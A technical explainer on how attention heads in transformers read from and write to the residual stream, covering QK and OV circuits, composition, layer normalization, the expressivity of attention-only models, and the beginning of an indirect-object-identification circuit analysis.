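# What Attention Heads Do in Transformer Circuits and How to Establish It

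## How attention heads read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

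Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal values, what procedure the network carries out. For a single attention head, this means finding where in the text it takes information from, what it passes on, and what later parts of the model do with the result. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. Most of the mathematics in this area goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which developed it on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. The paper rearranges the multiplications a transformer already performs so that each head has its own term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, still starts from this decomposition.

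### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, about 50,000. A lookup table, the embedding $W_E$, assigns each token a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the stream, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and then writes to it, which means that it adds a vector of the same length. After $L$ layers the stream at position $i$ is a plain running sum:

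$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}\right)$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a component can remove earlier information only by adding the negative of what was written. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logits at position $i$ are the prediction for the token at position $i+1$. Because $W_U$ is linear, it can act on each part of the running sum separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the logits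 as a sum of one contribution from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the original embedding.

The stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole 768-dimensional space and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the logits unchanged. In practice, the training algorithm and the number format slightly favour the given coordinates. Information is carried by directions and subspaces, so two heads that write to different subspaces need not interfere with each other, and a later head can read from one subspace without reading from the other.

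### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map the stream down to a much smaller space, 64-dimensional in GPT-2 small, and the fourth, $W_O$, maps back up. At each position $j$ the head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Take a destination position $i$, the place where the head will write. For each source position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes a score, the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over the sources turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

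$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. Positions after $i$ get no weight, which keeps the model from peeking at the token it has to predict. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the average back to the size of the stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

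The model adds $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Since a head's attention weights must sum to one, it cannot attend to nothing. When no source matches, many heads put their weight on the first token, where the value vector tends to be small, so little information moves. A large attention weight alone is therefore poor evidence that a head did anything. Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the value vector for this reason.

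Textbooks and code usually present the last step differently. They stack the averaged values of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, shows that the two versions agree:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

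Stacking the heads' outputs and multiplying them by a single output matrix runs faster. Writing the same computation as a sum, with one term per head, shows that heads in the same layer neither read nor change each other's output, which is why we can talk about what an individual head does.

### Two matrices in place of four

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, and substituting their definitions makes them disappear:

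$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first matrix is the core of the QK circuit, the part of the computation that determines where the head attends. The second is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes it. The destination has a say only in how much weight each source gets. Once the weights are set, a source contributes the same vector whatever the destination token is.

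Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, so each has 589,824 entries. But each is the product of a 768-by-64 and a 64-by-768 matrix, which together have only 98,304 entries, so its rank is at most 64. A head therefore reads from at most a 64-dimensional subspace of each of its inputs and writes to at most a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The factorization is also not unique, since replacing $W_O$ by $W_O R$ and $W_V$ by $R^{-1} W_V$, for any invertible $R$, leaves the product unchanged. Individual entries of a value vector therefore have no meaning by themselves, so researchers study the products to interpret a head.

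Newer architectures complicate this a little. With rotary position encoding, a popular method, the model rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score depends on the distance between them. This puts a rotation between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$ that differs for each distance, so no single $W_{QK}$ describes the head at all distances. In grouped-query attention, which Barez and colleagues list among the variants in current use, several heads share one $W_K$ and one $W_V$. Each head keeps its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so it still has its own two products.

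### A head worked by hand

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "red", "blue" and "or", a two-dimensional stream, and a single head of dimension one. The prompt is "red blue or", and the embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). There is no position encoding. Let $W_Q = (1, 1)$, $W_K = (1, -1)$ and $W_V = (1, -1)$, and let $W_O$ be the column $(1, -1)^{\top}$. The two products are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

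and each has rank one. At the last position the query is 1 + 1 = 2. The scores are this query times each key; the square root of the head's dimension is 1 and changes nothing.

| Source | Stream vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | $W_{OV}\,x_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.867 | (1, −1) |
| blue | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 | 0.016 | (−1, 1) |
| or | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.117 | (0, 0) |

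The weighted sum of the last column is 0.867 × (1, −1) + 0.016 × (−1, 1) = (0.851, −0.851). The head adds this to the stream, changing it from (1, 1) to (1.851, 0.149). Let the rows of the unembedding be (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "blue" and (−1, −1) for "or".

| Next token | Logit from the embedding | Logit from the head | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.851 | 1.851 | 0.83 |
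| blue | 1 | −0.851 | 0.149 | 0.15 |
| or | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.02 |

Without the head, "red" and "blue" have equal logits. The head produces the entire 1.702 logit difference between them because it attends mostly to "red" and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

### Freezing the pattern and expanding the model

Apart from normalization, the only kind of non-linear step in an attention-only transformer (one without MLP layers) is the softmax, together with the query-key product inside it. Elhage and colleagues remove this non-linearity with a thought experiment that is also easy to run. The model runs once while every attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern. The $A_{ij}$ are then constants, so every remaining operation is a matrix multiplication or an addition, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

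If we replace "red" with "blue" in the first position and hold the recorded attention weights fixed, the toy head writes (−0.883, 0.883). If the head recomputes its weights instead, they shift towards "or" because "blue" has a low key, and the output shrinks to (−0.213, 0.213). Freezing the attention weights isolates the OV side exactly, but it incorrectly predicts what the model would do on a different input whenever the change also moves attention.

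Linearity allows one to multiply the model out. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, encoded as a vector with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. In a one-layer attention-only model,

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which passes through no head. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent at most which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the other terms belongs to one head. Its matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, and its entries give how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A matching matrix, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention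 score for each pair of tokens. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls these the full OV and QK circuits, while Elhage and colleagues call them simply the OV and QK circuits. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) starts its analysis of a very small trained model from the same two matrices.

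With 50,000 tokens, a full OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, though its rank is still at most 64. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a model this way to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but nobody could hold all of it in their head. Reading entries one at a time can also mislead, because a head may have a zero where one expects a large number simply because another head already does that job.

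### How a later head uses an earlier one

With a second layer, heads can build on each other. Let $u_j$ be what a first-layer head wrote at position $j$, so that a second-layer head reads $x_j + u_j$ there, with $x_j$ the embedding. Leaving out the square root, its attention score is

$$(x_i + u_i)^{\top} W_{QK} (x_j + u_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK} x_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK} x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK} u_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK} u_j$$

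The first term is all that a one-layer model has. The second is query composition: the earlier head's output at the destination changes what the later head attends to. The third is key composition, where the earlier output at the source changes how strongly that source attracts attention. The fourth combines both. Value composition concerns the OV side instead. Here the later head attends to position $j$ and passes on what the earlier head had put there, which adds

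$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} A^{(2)}_{ij} A^{(1)}_{jk}\; W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_k$$

to its output. This term has the form of a single head with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and OV matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

Nanda's glossary illustrates query, key and value composition with hypothetical mechanisms for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In query composition, an earlier component has recorded at "in" that a place name should follow, and this shapes the later head's query. In key composition, an earlier component has marked "Tower" as the end of a proper name, which makes the later head attend more to that position. In value composition, the position of "Tower" already holds the information "is in Paris", and the later head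 moves it to "in". Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, typically depend on key composition.

Because the residual stream is a sum, every head receives part of its input from each head in earlier layers. The term "composition" applies when that part makes a real difference to what the later head does, though there is no sharp threshold. The number of candidate pairs grows quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible virtual head.

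Elhage and colleagues used frozen attention patterns to test whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer attention-only model. They recorded the patterns, then reran the model with them, saving each head's output but keeping it out of the stream. The saved outputs therefore contained no contribution from other heads. In the next run, they inserted these outputs. Adding the effects of single heads reduced the loss (the error in predicting the next token) a great deal, while adding the effects of pairs reduced it only slightly. This rules out an important role for value composition in this one small model. The test doesn't measure the importance of query and key composition, whose effects the frozen patterns already contain, and the researchers suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

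### What MLP layers and normalization change

An MLP layer adds $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$ to the stream vector $x$ at each position, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices and $g$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry of $W_{\text{in}} x$. In GPT-2 small the intermediate vector has 3,072 entries, called neurons. The layer moves no information between positions. Because $g$ is non-linear, freezing the attention patterns no longer makes the whole model linear, and a path expansion has to stop at each MLP layer and restart after it. This is a large gap in the account, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. However, the formulas for the heads still hold, and the stream is still the sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs. Newer MLP designs, such as the mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, change the computation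 inside the block but still add its result to the stream.

Layer normalization is the other omission. Before each layer reads the stream, and once more before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. One can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighbouring weight matrices. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, each component's effect on the logits depends on what all the others wrote.

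The usual workaround is to record $\sigma$ during a run and treat it as a constant, but this can misstate a head's effect. Suppose the toy model divides its final vector by the root mean square of the entries, a simpler variant of layer normalization that Llama 2 uses. For (1.851, 0.149), the root mean square is 1.313. With that scale held fixed, the head contributes 0.851 / 1.313 = 0.648 to the logit of "red". But removing the head's output returns the vector to (1, 1) and lowers the scale to 1, so the true effect is only 0.410, the drop in the logit from 1.410 to 1.

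Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each head's credit for the correct token, computed with a recorded scale, with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. They then removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one place at a time and retraining briefly after each step, because removing it all at once broke the model beyond repair. In the resulting GPT-2 small, the discrepancy was exactly zero, as the algebra requires, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalization.

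After this change, the models' loss on a filtered set of test text was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the better of two normalized versions. The largest model also failed badly on a handful of unusual sequences outside that set. So the additive picture can be made exact for models of this class with only a small increase in loss on the filtered text. In an ordinary GPT-2, ranking heads by their direct contribution to a logit is accurate enough to choose which heads to examine, but not to determine how much any of them matters.

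## Judging whether a model with only attention can do the task

The algebra in the previous section works best on attention-only transformers, so it helps to know which tasks these models can do. Depth matters most, since one layer is much weaker than two. A deep stack works only if every layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Until 2026, researchers mostly guessed at what MLP layers contribute beyond that.

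### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

A model with no layers has only the direct path, so it can at best match how often each token follows another in the training text. Even that match is approximate, because the full table of these frequencies has 50,000 rows and columns, and the model's stream has only a few hundred dimensions.

One attention layer adds effects that involve three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and a candidate next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can come between the source and the current token. In one of their models, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset". They describe a one-layer model as word-pair statistics plus one table of skip-trigrams per head.

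A head cannot store an arbitrary table of triples, however. With $a$ the source, $b$ the current token and $c$ the candidate, its effect has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ is the entry of the full OV matrix. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Say that it gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at", and that attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay".

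| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| at | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". No choice of numbers avoids this, because the two rows are always proportional. Two heads could avoid it if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". The direct path can also make "mind" less likely after "at", but it does so in every context, including those where "at mind" would be right. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their trained one-layer models. They suspect that sharing a head still benefits the model overall, but they did not measure how much the errors increase the loss.

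### What competition for attention adds

Because the softmax divides by a total over all positions, an attention weight depends on every token in the context, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The factored form treats the weight as a function of only two tokens. The dependence on the other tokens makes a one-layer model strictly more capable than a set of skip-trigrams.

Take a language with only four strings: "A C ? yes", "A D ? no", "B C ? no" and "B D ? yes". The task is to predict the last token. Neither earlier token helps by itself, since "yes" and "no" remain equally likely whichever one we look at. Skip-trigrams with fixed effects contribute a number $s$ for the first token and a number $t$ for the second, and the word-pair term contributes a constant $k$ because the current token is always "?". For the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" to have the right sign,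 we need

$$s_A + t_C + k > 0, \quad s_B + t_D + k > 0, \quad s_A + t_D + k < 0, \quad s_B + t_C + k < 0$$

The left-hand sides of the first two have the same sum as those of the last two, and this sum cannot be both positive and negative. So no set of skip-trigrams solves the task.

A single attention layer with two heads can do the task. Head 1 gives "B" an attention score of 10, "C" and "D" a score of 0, and everything else a score of −10. It adds 1 to the logit difference when it attends to "C", subtracts 1 when it attends to "D", and writes nothing when it attends to "B". Head 2 is the same with "A" in place of "B", except that it subtracts 1 for "C" and adds 1 for "D".

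| Prompt | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 adds | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 adds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C ? | C | +1 | A | 0 | yes |
| A D ? | D | −1 | A | 0 | no |
| B C ? | B | 0 | C | −1 | no |
| B D ? | B | 0 | D | +1 | yes |

"B" has no effect on the logits through head 1's OV matrix, so a list of that head's strongest skip-trigrams would leave it out, even though "B" determines whether the head has any effect. A language model could use the same mechanism on a larger scale. For example, a head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles might attend to programming keywords in source code and write nothing.

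The model can still be described accurately in terms of skip-trigrams that compete for attention. But which of them win depends on which tokens occur together, and the weights alone do not contain that information. It is less clear how much trained one-layer language models depend on this kind of competition.

### Why a second layer matters

In the induction task, the model has to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads do this in two steps, one per layer. A single layer can do it only if it is very large, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$-bit numbers solves the task on inputs of length $n$, then

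$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product on the left must grow at least in proportion to $n$. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the number of bits has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$.

The proof converts the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds a position in that string. Alice may send one message, after which Bob must name the bit at his position. Since Alice does not know the position, her message has to tell all $2^k$ strings apart, so it needs at least $k$ bits. Now the two of them jointly write an input for the transformer. Alice's bits fill the even places. Bob fills the odd places with zeros, except that he puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the very end. If Alice's bits are 1011 and Bob wants the third, the input is

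$$0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;?\;\;1\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

and the correct output at the end, the token that followed the earlier question mark, is Bob's bit.

At the last position, each head computes a weighted average of value vectors. In a one-layer model, each position's contribution depends only on its own token, its place, and the final question mark, which both players know. So Alice can compute her half of the average without Bob. For each head, she sends the average over her positions and their total weight, using $C\,h\,m\,p$ bits in all for some constant $C$. Bob adds his half and runs the rest of the model. This solves the message problem, so $C\,h\,m\,p$ must be at least $k = (n-1)/2$. The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits may already contain information about the token before it, which Bob chose, so she can no longer compute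 her half alone.

The theorem allows any computation on each position before and after the attention step, so adding an MLP layer would not help. But it describes how the layer's size must grow with the length of the input, and it rules out little for models of realistic size. A layer as large as one of GPT-2 small's, with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, has $hmp$ = 147,456, and the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. The proof does not rule out such a layer solving the task at that length. However, Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and others struggled to train one-layer models on the task but succeeded with two layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show that a single layer of limited size cannot recognize Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets.

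Wang, E and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Transformers Get Rich* that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough for a version of the basic task that averages over all earlier occurrences, with an error that does not depend on the length of the input. Matching the last several tokens instead of one takes more heads in their construction, because each first-layer head fetches the token at a different distance back. They use MLP layers only for a more general notion of similarity, which could, for instance, count opposites as a match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can handle matches of any fixed length, whereas an earlier construction with one head per layer used three layers.

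The number of layers a model needs can depend on how many lookups the task chains together. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a task in which the model repeats a lookup $k$ times. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first lookup goes from the last "a" to the previous "a", which is followed by "b". The second goes from that "b" to the previous "b", which is followed by "c", so the answer for two lookups is "c". If a widely used conjecture about parallel computation holds, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of $k$, unless the model is much larger.

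### Why depth depends on the residual stream

Stacking attention layers is useless, or worse, if each layer replaces the vectors it reads. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed such a network, without MLP layers, and proved that the vectors at all positions become identical as depth increases. They call this rank collapse, since a matrix with identical rows has rank one. Let $R$ be what remains of the table of vectors after subtracting from every row the single vector that fits them all best. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

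$$\|R^{L}\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^{L}-1}{2}} \|R^{0}\|^{3^{L}}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights. If the bracket equals 1 and $R$ starts at size 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The size gets cubed at every layer because differences between positions enter three times, through the query, the key and the value. When the vectors are nearly equal, every position attends in nearly the same way and so computes nearly the same average.

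A normal transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream (a skip connection), which leaves a path on which a token's own vector bypasses every layer. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and all three collapsed quickly. For networks with skip connections, they proved only that some settings of the weights avoid collapse. They also tested six-layer toy networks, scoring paths separately by the number of heads they pass through. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8 at memorizing random labels, while long paths did little better than guessing. This fits with the small effect of virtual heads in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested.

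Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalization does nothing to prevent collapse, but Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, cite a later proof that it can. Their own attention-only model keeps the residual stream and came close to GPT-2 in language modelling, even though each head uses the same matrix for its queries, keys and values. So collapse is a reason to keep the residual stream, but we can infer little from it about the attention-only models that people train.

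### Building MLP layers out of heads

Attention heads can also take over the work of MLP layers exactly, if one is willing to use enough of them. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, start from a neuron with the activation function SiLU, which converts an input $x$ into $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. They replace it with a head of dimension one that can attend to only two places, the current position and an extra "bias" token. The score is 0 for the current position and $-x$ for the bias token, so the softmax gives

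$$\text{softmax}(0, -x) = \big(\sigma(x),\; \sigma(-x)\big)$$

The value is $x$ at the current position and 0 at the bias token, so the head's weighted average is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is exactly the neuron's output. For $x = 2$, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the output is 1.76. For $x = -2$, the weights swap and the output is −0.24. The OV matrix then writes the result in the neuron's output direction. The same construction approximates ReLU and GELU, two other common activation functions.

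The construction needs one head per neuron. In GPT-3, this would add 49,152 heads to the 96 already in each layer, and the new heads would run more slowly than the matrix multiplications they replace. They also need an unusual mask that hides every position but two. The weights can encode the mask instead, but Huben and Morris calculate that for GPT-2 this would add a term of about 1.6 billion to the attention scores, which would interfere with training. They hoped the construction would let researchers apply the methods that work on heads to MLP layers. But these heads move no information between positions, and each is as hard to interpret as the neuron it replaces. Huben and Morris acknowledge that the main obstacle is the number of heads.

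More generally, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* that two attention layers, combined only with linear maps, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Their construction stores a grid of possible output values and uses the softmax to select the nearest one. With $p$ grid values over a range from $a$ to $b$, the grid contributes an error of at most $(b-a)/p$. To make room for the grid, a linear map before the attention step spreads the input over $p$ columns, which an ordinary language model doesn't do. Theorems like this show that suitable weights exist, but not how large the model must be for a given task or whether training would find those weights.

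### A controlled comparison

It is hard to design a fair experiment on whether MLP layers matter in practice, because deleting them from a transformer reduces its parameters, its computation and its number of non-linear steps all at once. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares one attention-only model with three standard models, each matched to it in a different respect. The attention-only model has 20 layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 24.13 million parameters, and it needs about 0.40 billion arithmetic operations per training token. All four models trained on 105 billion tokens from SYNTH, a synthetic corpus of questions with worked reasoning and answers. The study searched for the best learning rate separately for each design.

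| What the standard model matches | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Operations per token (billions) | Its lead in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 24.12 | 0.20 | 0.0055 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 | 0.39 | 0.263 |
| Depth | 20 | 87.06 | 0.72 | 0.470 |

A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms. A lead of 0.47 nats means that the standard model gave the correct token about 1.6 times as much probability as the attention-only model did, on a geometric average. At 0.0055 nats, the factor is 1.0055. The lead is larger when the standard model has more extra parameters. It has more parameters even when both models use equal computation, because much of attention's computation goes to comparing pairs of positions, which takes no parameters. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that MLP layers matter mainly as a place to put parameters, and that extra attention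 layers can hold them almost as well.

The gap of 0.0055 nats is small but probably real. Two pairs of runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 0.0055 and 0.0054, while two runs that should have been equivalent differed by 0.0015. In a third pair, the attention-only model was better by 0.049, but only because the standard model became unstable near the end of training. With parameter counts matched, the gap shrank from 0.046 at 5 billion training tokens to 0.019 at 30 billion and 0.0055 at 105 billion. With training fixed at 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 for models with 16 to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

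The comparison at matched parameters may favor the attention-only model, though. The researchers tried several depths for that model and found 20 layers best, but they report no such search for the four-layer standard model. A standard model with a better shape might have had a larger lead.

### Where the gap sits

An attention-only model should have the most trouble when there is little context. With a single token, every head must attend to it with weight 1. Each layer then multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and the network is linear except for one rescaling per layer. Huben and Morris's heads avoid this limit only because the bias token gives them a second place to attend to.

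The attention-only model trails mostly on questions, which come first in SYNTH documents and so have little text before them to draw on. The documents mark the question, reasoning and answer, so the loss on each can be compared. At 31 billion training tokens, the attention-only model trailed by 0.052 nats per token on questions, 0.008 on reasoning and 0.011 on answers. At 105 billion tokens, it still trailed by 0.038 on questions but was slightly ahead on the rest. The overall gap is small because questions make up only about 6% of the tokens. Both models had seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the figures show where the gap is but not how large it would be on new text.

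This result contradicted Ndubuaku and colleagues, who had expected the largest gap on answers that require memorized facts. They revised their account and tested it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, where more of the prediction depends on knowledge that the context doesn't supply. Before training, they registered a prediction that the gap at matched parameters would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats, and the measured gap was 0.040 nats.

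This is good evidence, but less striking than it first appears. The web-text models trained on 31.5 billion tokens, and at about that budget the gap on synthetic text was already close to 0.02, so 0.040 should be compared with roughly 0.02 rather than 0.0055. The registered range therefore began near the gap expected if web text made no difference. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

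The benchmark results are mixed. On SciQ, which asks science questions and supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 0.742 and the standard model with equal parameters scored 0.661. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the standard model scored 0.134 and the attention-only model 0.111. But the 87-million-parameter standard model, which had by far the lowest loss, also scored 0.111 on LAMBADA, and the attention-only model scored higher than the standard one in the pair trained on web text. Ndubuaku and colleagues infer that whether a task tests recall or use of the context depends on the model's training data. Most other benchmark scores are near chance at this model size, so I would put more weight on the loss figures.

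### Stability and weight spectra

QK-normalization was essential for training the attention-only model. It rescales each query and key vector before the dot product, which keeps attention scores from growing out of control. Without it, training diverged and ended at a loss of 8.28, compared with 2.13 for the baseline. The researchers claim this only for the learning rate they chose, so a lower rate might have worked. Removing the additions to the residual stream raised the loss by 0.75 nats, a large increase, but training did not fail completely. With them in place, the vectors stayed far from rank collapse, and the effective rank never fell below 173 out of 512 in the 20-layer model. Stacks of 48 layers also trained without trouble.

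Ndubuaku and colleagues then looked at how the weight matrices changed during training. They used the stable rank, which is computed from a matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions:

$$\text{stable rank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

A matrix's stable rank is 1 if the matrix acts in one direction only, and higher if it acts about equally in many. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. In standard models, the stable rank of the matrix that writes the MLP layer's output kept rising until the learning rate began to fall. In attention-only models, the stable rank of $W_O$ rose this way instead. The researchers think a model learns early where to attend but goes on storing content for much longer, in whichever matrices write to the residual stream. That fits the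 split between QK and OV circuits. But stable rank does not measure stored knowledge, and the researchers did not test their interpretation by altering the matrices.

These models are all tiny, with 6 to 87 million parameters, and all but one pair, which was trained on web text, learned from a single synthetic corpus. The researchers, all eight of whom work for Cactus Compute, expect a wider gap for larger models on text that requires more stored knowledge. At equal parameters, the attention-only model also needs about twice the computation per token, so it is mainly useful when memory is scarce or when someone wants to analyse the model.

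The near-tie also applies only to models that were trained without MLP layers from the start and used the freed parameters for more attention. It doesn't justify ignoring the MLP layers in a model such as GPT-2, which learned to rely on them. An attention-only model is at the smallest disadvantage on tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking which of two names has appeared only once.

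## A complete small case: two heads that pick the name not repeated

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task to 26 heads. Rabin Adhikari's *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* simplifies the task enough that one attention layer can solve it. The model is small enough that we can work out by hand what it has to do and compare that with what training produced.

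Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker. The model then has to output the name that wasn't repeated. There are six names, which make 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so there are 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLP layers or normalization, and the residual stream is 8 numbers wide. A single head has width 8 and two heads have width 4 each, so adding the second head doesn't add parameters.

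If A and B are the names in the first and second places, the model has to answer A after "A B B" and B after "A B A".

### A solution worked out by hand

The argument in this subsection is not in Adhikari's paper. It assumes that the model treats all six names alike. The last position always holds the same marker, so its query never changes, and a head's attention weights on the three names, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, depend only on the names' positions. Attending to a name with weight $w$ changes that name's logit, relative to all other names, by $cw$, where $c$ is the head's copying strength.

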